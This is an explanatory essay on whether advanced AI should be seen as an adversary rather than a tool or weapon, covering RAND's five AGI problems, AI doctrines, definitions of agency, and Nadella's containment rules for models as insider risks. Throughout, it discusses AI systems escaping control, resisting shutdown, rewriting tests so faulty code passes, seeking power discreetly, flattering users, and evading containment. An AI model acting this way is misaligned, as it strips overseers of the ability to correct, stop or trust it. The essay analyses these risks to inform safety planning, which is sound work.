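# Advanced AI as an Adversary Rather Than a Tool or Weapon: What the Framing Means and What It Changes for Strategy

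## How security policy describes advanced AI

National security analysts describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) both as an instrument and as an actor. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) includes both descriptions. Jim Mitre, a vice-president of RAND, a nonprofit American public policy and defence research organisation, presented the five problems to a United States Senate subcommittee in March 2025. One is "wonder weapons", the possibility that whoever has the right AI system gains a sudden and decisive military advantage. Another is "artificial entities", the possibility that an AI system behaves independently enough to become an actor in world affairs.

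Security policy mostly follows the instrument framing, in which AI extends the power of its operator, the state, company or person on whose behalf the system runs. On that view, who has the best AI matters most. Under the adversary framing, governments should treat advanced AI as an actor whose aims may conflict with everyone's, including its operator's. If that is right, the first state to build such a system may have created an opponent to itself.

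### RAND's five problems

Mitre took his list from a paper he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had published the month before. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks.

1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly yield a capability that decides a conflict, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind.
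2. Systemic shifts: as armed forces adopt AGI at scale, power might move towards the states that make the best use of it, which need not be the states that invented it.
3. Empowered nonexperts: AGI might serve as a "malicious mentor" that explains to people without training how to make a dangerous weapon, such as virulent malware.
4. Artificial entities: AGI might break out of the computers on which its developers keep it, operate across the internet beyond human control and resist shutdown.
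5. Instability: states and companies racing for AGI might bring on a conflict through what they believe about the technology and about each other, whether or not the beliefs are true.

With wonder weapons, systemic shifts and empowered nonexperts, a person or government directs the AI, and the danger comes from how they use it. Instability comes from competitors' fears. Only the artificial entities are dangerous in themselves, so most of the list fits the framing of AI as an instrument.

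Mitre did not rank the five and said only that each might happen. In a video RAND published with the testimony, he urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to plan for contingencies, including a loss of control over an AI system and a surprise Chinese lead. He did not discuss whether searching for such a weapon could itself cause the loss of control, as people who hold the adversary framing think it could.

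### What kind of AI the debate concerns

The debate about AI as an actor concerns AI agents, which *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes as AI tools with the power to take action on their own. The idea seems far-fetched to anyone picturing a chatbot, which waits for a question and answers it. By October 2026, agents that write software had taken on a crucial role in engineering AI itself, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, together with Elon Musk, had agreed that AI might be outgrowing people's ability to understand and monitor it, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026).

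Definitions of AGI vary a little. Mitre's covers both human-level and superhuman performance across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, while Rendall and colleagues require AGI to match the most competent humans. To show why a defence ministry should care, Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million top-one-per-cent programmers at the touch of a button. The number matters as much as the skill, because a state with enough computers can run a million copies of a program far sooner than it could train a million elite programmers. Rendall and colleagues report that many experts now expect AGI within a decade and that a few maintain it has already arrived.

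Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The step to superintelligence from AGI, which matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, could be short, because AGI could presumably do AI research. The AGI would help build a better system, which would do the research faster, and so on. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

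The US government has recently begun to use the same word for AI in general, including systems that no researcher would call superintelligent. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that US documents would now call AI "super intelligence". By November, the menu above a White House press release about a presidential interview (*ICYMI*, 2026) listed "Lead the World in SI" first among its top priorities.

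### Terms for failures of control

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or operator intended. Suppose a company wants working software, but its coding agent has learnt in training to aim for a high score on the tests. If the agent quietly rewrites the tests so that faulty software passes, it is competent but misaligned in a small way.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect an AI system. In Mitre's account, this might happen because an AI that pursues an objective has an incentive to resist shutdown, since it cannot pursue anything once it is off. This incentive does not depend on hostility to people or on feelings of any kind.

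Misuse is harm that people cause by successfully directing an AI system. In Mitre's "malicious mentor" example, the AI does exactly what its user asks. Better control over AI systems therefore does not remove the danger of misuse, and may increase it if a hostile government has that control.

### Terms from military strategy

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. A state can do this by threatening punishment or by building defences that would make the act fail. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment, because a country that suffers a nuclear attack can still destroy the attacker with its remaining weapons. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon, a first cyber strike that disables the victim's ability to retaliate in kind, would remove the threat of punishment in cyberspace. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar worry that AI might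 make an enemy's nuclear deterrent worthless, either by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by running a missile defence that stops every missile.

A state that could do such things to all its rivals would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all of them. Analysts disagree about whether AI could provide one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, expect espionage to erase any lead before it becomes decisive.

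In an arms race, rival states build up their weapons in response to one another. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to be safe make the other less safe and provoke a response. One government speeds up its AI programme for fear of falling behind. Its rival cannot tell whether the motive is defensive, so it speeds up too, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both can end up less secure even if neither wants a war. Judging a rival is harder with AI than with missiles because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI cannot be counted, and measurements of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Even the possibility that the winner would take over the world makes misjudging a rival more dangerous.

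### Three doctrines

These terms recur in experts' predictions about advanced AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts those predictions into three schools of thought. Its four authors take a side in the debate. Two work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and two at Conjecture, an AI company with similar concerns, and the paper ends with a call for international coordination. The classification is still useful because it separates what the schools disagree about from what they share.

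Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They reason that once AI does most AI research, progress depends on the quality of the AI a country already has, so a small lead soon grows by itself until nobody can close it. The leader would then apply its AI to weapons, including cyberattacks that leave rivals unable to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms, and defences against nuclear missiles. It could then disarm its rivals with few losses and little risk, and forbid them to build AI of their own. Adherents are describing AI as a weapon, and their whole argument depends on the assumption that the operator keeps the system under control.

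Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept much of this, including the speed, but reject the assumption about control. They think developers will probably build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it act on its operator's goals, and that it will be too good at planning for people to contain it afterwards. Most goals such a system might have would require energy, computers and raw materials, and it would eventually take what people need to live. The predicted outcomes include extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but have no say over their future. This view treats AI as an adversary, but the term fits only loosely because some of the scenarios involve no attack. In these, companies, armies and governments hand over one decision after another because the AI decides faster and more cheaply, until people can no longer take the decisions back.

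The replacement doctrine is the mildest and the most varied. Its adherents see AI as an ordinary tool that will take over much of the work people now do, faster and at lower cost, while states, markets and the balance of power go on in recognisable form. Some are optimistic about this, while others fear mass unemployment, extreme concentration of wealth and propaganda on a scale that democracies could not withstand. Many also expected slow progress. Amadori and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who put AGI many decades away, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought it would take years if not decades. Those forecasts date from 2025 or earlier, and the agents of late 2026 make them harder to defend. But someone can expect fast progress in AI and still doubt that it will overturn the international order.

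Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that real people fit the scheme imperfectly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies might turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage, which is close to the dominance doctrine. He has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, counting both AI failures and human misuse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the paper's clear examples of the dominance doctrine. Yet he wrote that, unless the control problem is solved, there is no particular reason to expect superintelligent systems to keep obeying people in the long run.

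The dominance and extinction camps therefore disagree about less than their names suggest. Both think that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to defeat any state, and that a badly aligned one would escape. They differ over whether engineers will find a reliable method of control in time.

### The instrument framing in official language

American officials have mostly spoken of advanced AI as something a state can acquire, much as it might acquire a missile. In its 2024 report to Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress set up to monitor the security implications of trade with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The new programme's purpose, according to the passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues,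 would be "racing to and acquiring" an AGI "capability".

Presidential statements since then have been similar. In a July 2025 press release, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House promised "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance". Trump told an AI summit that America had started the AI race and "is going to win it", and the White House circulated his words. When he said in January 2026 that the country was leading China "by a lot", Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, rated the remark half true because experts put the lead at a few months. According to *Трамп назвал самое мощное оружие современности* (Ilyukhin, 2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Vesti, Trump told journalists on 4 December 2026 that the most powerful weapon in the world today was the computer chip.

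His fullest answer to worries about control came in September 2026, after Amodei and other AI executives had called for a slowdown. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote in a post that Scribner quotes, adding that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also said that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad things and already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He proposed to restrain only humans, which is a reasonable answer to misuse but does not address the executives' worry that the systems themselves might outpace human monitoring.

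The day before, Trump had acknowledged a need for some regulation, without giving specifics, and had said that winning the competition with China would help address the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). This makes sense within the dominance doctrine, because the winner could set the rules for everyone else. The extinction camp sees it as backwards, because it expects the winner to be the first country with a system it cannot control.

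## What makes something a tool, a weapon, an agent or an adversary

The words tool, weapon, agent and adversary describe different properties, so more than one of them can fit the same thing. Tool and weapon describe whose purposes something serves. Agent describes how it works, particularly whether it changes course when circumstances change. Adversary describes its relation to someone else, since one country's adversary may be another's ally. People who argue about advanced AI often confuse these properties, for instance by treating proof that a system is an agent as proof that it is no longer a tool.

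### Tools and weapons

A tool is something whose effects follow its user's purposes, barring accidents. A car's brakes may fail, but they aren't pursuing anything, and a mechanic who repairs them can expect them to stay repaired. A thing stops being a tool when it keeps producing a result other than the one its user wants, no matter how the user tries to correct it.

A weapon is a tool for harming or coercing others. The definition includes coercion because many weapons have most of their effect without being fired. A missile in its silo, for example, affects what a rival government dares to do. To coerce a rival, the owner must be able to hold the weapon back as well as use it, because the rival has little reason to give in if the harm will come anyway. An AI system that its operator could not restrain would therefore be a poor instrument of coercion, however destructive it was.

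*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that all present AI systems are tools. On this view, people set the systems' purposes from outside, and the systems behave deterministically. ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question because its developers built in random parameters. When a system doesn't do its job, manufacturers and operators modify it until it does. Talk of AI "agents", on this view, mainly distracts from the companies and authorities that program, buy and deploy the systems. The paper states that its argument holds only as long as there is no AGI.

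The point about determinism is weak, because a chess program can be fully deterministic and still find a reply to everything its opponent tries. The philosopher List (2026) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that even free will, which requires more than agency, needs neither indeterministic algorithms nor unpredictable behaviour. The point about outside purposes is better, but it only helps if the system ends up with the purpose people intended. The strongest part of the case is that operators can still correct what goes wrong, but this is true of particular systems at a particular time and could change.

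### Agents

Software companies now apply the word "agent" to so many products that it has lost most of its meaning. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) lists uses ranging from language models exchanging messages in assigned roles to a system that searches the web, runs code and automates laboratory experiments.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, gives a much more exact definition. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive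 to price. The firm is therefore an agent and the rock isn't, even though both produce a result that somebody might have aimed at.

An example shows how the test works. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right and 0.30 if it heads left.

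Now the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to heading left, it has adapted to a change in what its actions achieve. The experimenter can instead keep the cheese usually on the right and change the ice so that the mouse slips more often than not. The mouse should then head left to end up on the right, and if it learns to do this, it is not just following a habit.

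Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They draw a causal diagram and add, for each variable, a second variable that represents the rule behind it. In the mouse example, these rules are how slippery the ice is, where the cheese tends to be, and how the mouse chooses. They then change one rule at a time. If the mouse's way of choosing changes in response when another rule is changed, the mouse is making a decision.

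The procedure can also distinguish ends from means. The mouse cares about its position only because of the cheese, so if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, changing the ice would no longer change what the mouse did. In principle, the same kind of experiment could show whether an AI system that acquires computing power values it for its own sake or only as a means to something else.

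In some cases, the result depends on what counts as part of the system. Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The old thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished program usually isn't, because it no longer adapts after training. They think a search for goal-directed behaviour should usually include the process that created the system.

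That conclusion about finished programs fits today's language models less well. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model adjusts its responses to what came earlier in a conversation, even though its parameters stay fixed. A coding agent that gets an error message and tries another command is adapting in the relevant sense, at least during the task.

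Miehling and colleagues at IBM build on the DeepMind definition. They say a system has agency if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. They treat agency as a matter of degree. A thermostat has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt. A self-driving car models what steering and braking will do, and humans can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted otherwise. In early 2025, they rated language models below the car at modelling outcomes, because a model that only answers prompts relies on correlations. A model that can run code and observe the result has more information about the effects of its actions.

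Their most useful distinction here is between autonomy in means and autonomy in ends. A system with autonomy in means works out how to reach a goal that someone has given it, while a system with autonomy in ends generates its own goals. The definition of agency requires only autonomy in means, so an agent can also be a tool. For example, a coding agent is both if it chooses its own methods and delivers the software its user wanted.

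#### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) takes an older and looser approach. He describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one traces the electrical events inside it, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, one relies on knowledge of the program. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, in which one assumes that the machine has certain information and goals, works out the most rational move, and expects the machine to make it.

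The prediction is the same whether or not the machine *really* has beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the choice of stance pragmatic, and the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the physical stance when repairing it.

The intentional stance works on almost anything. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, applies it to clams, thermostats and lightning, which an electrician had described to him as always wanting to find the best way to ground. This makes agency seem to depend on the observer, but Dennett maintained that beliefs are perfectly objective, even though one can detect them only by trying the stance and seeing how well it predicts. List argues similarly that if treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour well, that is evidence that it is one.

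Kenton and colleagues offer their definition as an alternative to the intentional stance, or an elaboration of it. Their definition is stricter because it depends on what a system would do in conditions it has not yet met, so it excludes the thermostat and the lucky rock. Applying it requires changing the system's conditions and observing what it does. A developer can do this with its own model, but a government facing a rival's AI, or an AI that has escaped onto the internet, mostly cannot and would have to guess the system's goals and information, much as Dennett's chess player does.

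The stricter definition also has problems. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that it does not specify which variables count as rules, so two diagrams of essentially the same situation can give opposite answers, and that the procedure is too theoretical to apply in practice. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether something is an agent always depends on a chosen frame of reference. Kenton and colleagues accept part of this, saying that what counts as a decision in their diagrams depends on which variables the modeller includes.

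This is less of a problem for security than it sounds, because the situation usually determines what the analysis should include. A pilot with a missile thirty seconds away needs to know what that missile can do, while a defence ministry planning for the next ten years should also consider the engineers who will improve the design.

### Adversaries

An adversary is an agent that has goals in conflict with another party's, can reason strategically about that party, and has enough power to matter. These conditions come from *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, who uses them to identify the AI systems with which a war would be conceivable.

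Goals conflict when one side's success gets in the way of the other's. This can happen even when both sides want the same thing, such as electricity, if there isn't enough for both. Goldstein expects such conflicts with AI partly because developers cannot write a goal directly into a system and have to instill it indirectly through training.

Strategic reasoning is the ability to predict what other agents will decide and plan accordingly. Goldstein breaks it down into planning, understanding what others believe and want, awareness of one's own situation, and deception. He thinks AI systems already had many of these skills by 2024, and cites a study from that year in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, beat humans on most tests of understanding others' beliefs and goals.

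Goldstein considers only AI with roughly human-level power, which could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or biological terrorism but would still have to worry about the human response. He excludes much weaker systems because they would pose little risk. He excludes vastly stronger ones because he analyses war as a failure of bargaining, and they would have little reason to bargain with helpless humans. Someone who only wants to know what to prepare for can drop this upper limit, since an AI too strong to bargain with would still be an opponent from the human point of view.

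In Goldstein's analysis, an adversary can be a single machine, a swarm of identical copies acting together, or a union of different AI systems held together by agreements.

#### Malice and consciousness

The conditions do not include malice or consciousness. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the standard illustration, an answer the physicist Stephen Hawking gave in an online question session. A teacher had written that in "The Terminator Conversation", which he was always having with his students, he told them that the software has no motives or evil intentions and only optimises a function that people wrote, so the real danger is unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases. Hawking agreed that the media misrepresented the worry, and said that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". His example was someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who probably doesn't hate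 ants but will still flood an anthill in the project's area.

Hawking's example shows that indifference can be as deadly as hatred, but it is a weaker example of an adversary because the engineer doesn't need to think about what the ants will do. Goldstein would say that there is no strategic conflict. Suppose the ants could read the plans and jam the sluice gates. The engineer would then have to predict their next move, hide the construction schedule and guard the gates, even without disliking them. People are more like these ants than Hawking's because they can switch machines off, which gives an AI a reason to plan against them.

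Rendall and colleagues call it a common misconception that an AI would need subjective experience to be a threat. Developers train systems to pursue complicated strategies, and the training works whether or not anything in the system resembles conscious thought. Some philosophers hold that beliefs and desires are a matter of interpretation. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that on this view even very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires, and sentience isn't required.

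### Forecast, planning assumption and attitude

Calling advanced AI an adversary can mean at least three things. It can be a forecast that AI systems will come to oppose people. Adherents of the extinction doctrine make this forecast, and evidence can count for or against it. It can also be a planning assumption, meaning that people should prepare in case AI systems oppose them. Finally, it can be an attitude, meaning that people should regard AI with suspicion and hostility, as they would an enemy.

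The planning assumption is routine in computer security. Unlike the wind that a bridge must withstand, an attacker looks for the weakest point, as a burglar looks for the weakest window. A system that works 99.99 per cent of the time may therefore be useless against attackers, because they will aim for the remaining 0.01 per cent. Security engineers design for a clever, patient attacker who knows how the system works, whether or not they believe they face one. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applies this approach to AI in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), writing that organisations must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start.

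A planning assumption still depends partly on a forecast, because precautions cost money and take time. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent half of a $1 billion loss. It pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 0.2 per cent, since 0.002 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $1 million. Someone who thinks that AI will probably never turn on its operators should still buy it. But halting a national AI programme would cost far more, so that decision depends much more on the forecast.

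Several disputes come from mixing up the three. Some people argue that there is no need to contain the AI systems in use because a hostile AI is improbable, but they are treating a planning assumption as a forecast. Few people expect a fire in their own house this year, and they buy insurance anyway. Others make the reverse mistake and assume that a company that installs an emergency shutdown must secretly expect its model to become hostile.

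Planning for an adversary is also different from being hostile to one. Banks require two signatures on large payments without regarding their clerks as thieves. A critic may object to calling AI an enemy because hostility is unjustified or could provoke the conflict people fear. That is a reason to avoid hostility, and perhaps some of the precautions, but hardly a reason to give a model unrestricted access to a bank's payment system.

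*AI Narrative Breakdown* raises the worry that people who blame a machine may hold its makers less responsible than they should. But predicting that a system will resist correction does not excuse its makers. If anything, a company that knew of the danger and deployed the system anyway would be more responsible for the harm.

### Six hard cases

The definitions are easier to judge against familiar things that seem to fall between them.

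| Case | Whose purpose does it serve? | Does it adapt when resisted? | Does it model its opponent? | Can anyone threaten or bargain with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | That of the side that fired it | Yes, but only by steering after the target | Only the target's path | No |
| Chess engine | Its owner's | Yes, at every move | Yes, as a player looking for good replies | Only inside the game |
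| Computer worm | Its author's, at least at first | Usually not, unless the author changes it | No | No, only with its author |
| Pathogen that spreads back to its user | Nobody's, once it is loose | Yes, over generations | No | No |
| Guard dog | Its owner's, mixed with its own | Yes | To some extent | Yes, with a stick or a piece of meat |
| Mercenary army | Its own, and its employer's while the pay lasts | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the enemy can do so too |

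A homing missile is less purposeful than it looks. It responds to resistance by following a plane that swerves, but like the thermostat, it does so only in the way its designers provided for. If a technician crossed the wires to its fins, it would steer the wrong way until it crashed. Its manufacturer can adapt, however, and when pilots learn to distract missiles with flares, engineers build a seeker that ignores flares. The pilot's adversary is therefore the organisation behind the missile, and the missile is that organisation's weapon. If the missile turned round and hit the plane that fired it, it would be a defective weapon but still wouldn't be an adversary.

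Of the machines on the list, the chess engine comes closest to meeting Goldstein's conditions. Its goal in the game conflicts with its opponent's, and it chooses moves by looking ahead to the replies. It lacks power, because no move it makes can stop its owner from closing the program. It is also fully a tool, since its owner bought it to play against. A system can therefore oppose a person with great skill and still serve that person's purposes, provided it cannot act outside the contest.

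A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Its author may lose control of it within hours, after which nobody can call it back, and it may well infect the author's own computers. An ordinary worm is still not an adversary, because it runs the same instructions everywhere and doesn't look for another way in once defenders have closed the hole it uses. A worm with a capable AI model inside it could look for another way in.

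The pathogen is a harder case because it does adapt. Suppose a state releases a virus against an enemy and the virus spreads back across the border. The state's doctors introduce a drug, and within months resistant strains take over. This adaptation comes from natural selection, not from any individual virus. Under the DeepMind definition, one could count the virus and the evolutionary process together as an agent, just as one can count the thermostat with its designers. Dennett would allow this too, since he thinks natural selection entitles an observer to treat unfamiliar creatures as if they had goals. But the virus does not anticipate the next drug or pretend to be harmless until the doctors relax. It therefore fails the condition of strategic reasoning, and is a weapon that the state no longer controls. A thing can be catastrophic for the state that released it without being an adversary,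 so someone who shows only that advanced AI could escape and do enormous damage has shown that it might be like the virus, not that it would be an adversary.

An owner uses a guard dog, but the dog has purposes of its own. Training and feeding bring those purposes close to the owner's, but the two still differ, so a burglar may get past the dog with a steak, and the dog occasionally bites a guest. Most owners manage this with a lead and a fence, and still think of the dog as theirs.

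The mercenary army is the only case that can meet all of Goldstein's conditions outside a game. Its soldiers want money and survival, and while the employer provides these, they serve as his weapon. If the pay stops or the enemy offers more, they may change sides, having considered how he is likely to respond. Nothing in the army's equipment or training has to change. The army was already an agent, and it becomes an adversary when its goals diverge from its employer's. The employer has some advantages that an AI developer might lack. He knows roughly what soldiers want, and they know that he can pay or execute them.

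### The insider

The guard dog and the mercenary army suggest a category between tool and adversary, for something that works on its user's behalf and has real access, but that the user can't fully trust. Companies call people in this position insiders. An insider, such as an employee or a contractor, could do more damage than an outsider because the organisation has let them in.

In October 2026, Nadella proposed that companies treat AI models as insider risks, because any sufficiently capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's influence, even if it is not malicious. The design has to allow for both. He notes that engineers used to be able to trace a program's behaviour to a particular piece of code, but nobody can do this for today's AI models. He wants companies to surround the models with controls that do not depend on the models' good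 behaviour, and he sets aside what he calls the hard problem of alignment.

Much of this is ordinary office security. Companies already check identities, limit what each person can open, and keep logs. Nadella mainly adds that the controls must sit outside the model. He bases this on a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He wants models to show their reasoning in readable form, but does not think this is enough, because what a model writes may not reflect its actual reasoning. He also does not think companies can rely on one model to watch another, since both may be opaque.

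Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, counts seven rules in the essay. In brief, they are:

1. No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should verify its own work.
2. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter.
3. Companies should continuously test the whole system, including how it behaves under attack and when parts of it fail.
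4. The organisation using a model should decide for itself what the model can access and do.
5. No model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence for judging that behaviour.
6. An authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task.
7. After a failure, companies should promptly tell the people affected, and share what went wrong with the rest of the industry.

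The proposal is to plan as if the model could act as an adversary, without predicting that it will or being hostile toward it. A company can do this while believing that its model is harmless and continuing to give it useful work. The plan also covers a case that the word "adversary" leaves out, where an outsider has tricked or taken over a model that has no conflicting goals of its own.

But the comparison with human insiders is imperfect. Companies restrain their employees partly by watching them and partly through wages, promotions and the prospect of prison. Nadella's rules for models include no equivalent of wages or prison. They limit what a model can do or make sure that people find out what it did, so they depend on the limits holding. Limits that are a reasonable precaution against a dishonest employee would be a poor one against a model that could get around them. Nadella seems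 aware of this, since he writes that more advanced models will need more advanced containment, which the industry has yet to standardise.

The rules also assume that the organisation controls the computers the model runs on. They were written for companies that deploy AI in their own offices. An emergency brake is useless against a model that has copied itself elsewhere or that a hostile government operates.

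## The argument that highly capable AI could not be reliably directed

Nadella's controls work only while the limits around a model hold. People who forecast that advanced AI will become an adversary think those limits would fail against a sufficiently capable system. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers are building agents, because agents are useful.
2. Training does not reliably give an agent the aims its developers intended.
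3. Power and resources help with most aims, and a shutdown gets in the way of them.
4. A sufficiently capable agent could gain power and avoid shutdown even if people resisted.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That is more than enough to justify using the conclusion as a planning assumption, even though it is slightly below even odds.

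The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, is far more confident. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), it says it expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. The Oxford philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines much the same argument and finds several of its steps speculative.

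### Developers are building agents

People find it useful to give an AI system a goal and leave it to work. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, date the rise of agents to 2025, when products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began to automate software tasks that take hours. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) predicts that companies and governments trying to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective agents, even if those agents are deceptive.

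Some philosophers doubt that a machine can have goals. They think having a goal means caring about something, or "giving a damn", as John Haugeland put it, and that caring requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales answers that developers might one day build systems that care. He also doubts that a system has to care in this sense to be dangerous.

A more practical objection is that developers could build very capable AI without building agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that AI take the form of many separate services, each with a bounded task. Together, the services could do everything a superintelligence could, including AI research, without any one of them pursuing its own goals in the world.

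Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, similarly wants developers to start from a problem and build only what it requires. He complained in Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, that someone who wants help with a calendar now has to use a system that also has expertise in nuclear physics and virology. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) locates the danger in the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but has no autonomy. A self-driving car is highly autonomous but not general.

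The usual reply is that competition favours agents. Unlike a tool, an agent can keep working at its own speed without waiting for its user, and a company can run fifty of them at once. *Keep the Future Human* describes the military version, in which generals have to defer to AI, or put it in charge, for fear of giving the enemy a decisive advantage. A general-purpose chatbot can also be converted into an agent in an afternoon, which isn't possible with a narrow tool like AlphaFold. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Aguirre, described connecting a language model to his email and bank account and telling it to make him money.

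Aguirre largely accepts this reply. He thinks the cost of computing pushes companies slightly towards smaller, more specialised models, but that markets mostly push the other way. *Keep the Future Human* therefore calls for legal remedies: tracking the computing power that goes into AI, capping it by law and in hardware, holding developers strictly liable for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, and raising safety standards as the risk rises. So the first premise is about what companies choose to do under pressure. Governments could change that pressure, but by late 2026 the leading companies had chosen to build agents.

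### Training does not reliably fix an agent's aims

Developers cannot write an aim directly into a model, so they reward some of its behaviour and adjust its parameters to make that behaviour more likely. But several aims can produce the same behaviour during training. An assistant that aims to help its users will act like one that aims to please them as long as helping users pleases them. The two will act differently once a flattering lie would please the user more, and the model may already be in use by then.

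It is also hard to say exactly what one wants. In Greenberg's example, the agent does 20,000 things to make money while its owner sleeps. Aguirre thought the owner would almost certainly object to some of them, because the instruction mentioned money but not the law, ethics or the owner's reputation. The owner could add those constraints, but would have to think of them all. Otherwise, the agent would have to know its owner's preferences in great detail and care about them.

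*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) warns that trainers who penalise power-seeking may reward models that seek power discreetly, since trainers can penalise only the power-seeking they notice.

Optimists point out that developers have advantages no employer has. They can inspect and alter every parameter in a model, test it in thousands of simulated situations, and go back to an earlier version if they dislike the result. Language models also learn a lot about human values from the text they train on. Bales also raises the possibility that imperfect control is good enough, because a system needs only minimal respect for people to leave them unharmed, or that training instils something like moral rules about which means are acceptable.

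But a model could learn human values without adopting them, just as a con artist can understand a victim's hopes without sharing them. Access to the model's parameters also helps less than it sounds, because nobody can yet say what most of them do. A reader's reply to *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that people could have no direct insight into a more intelligent being's mental processes, let alone control over them.

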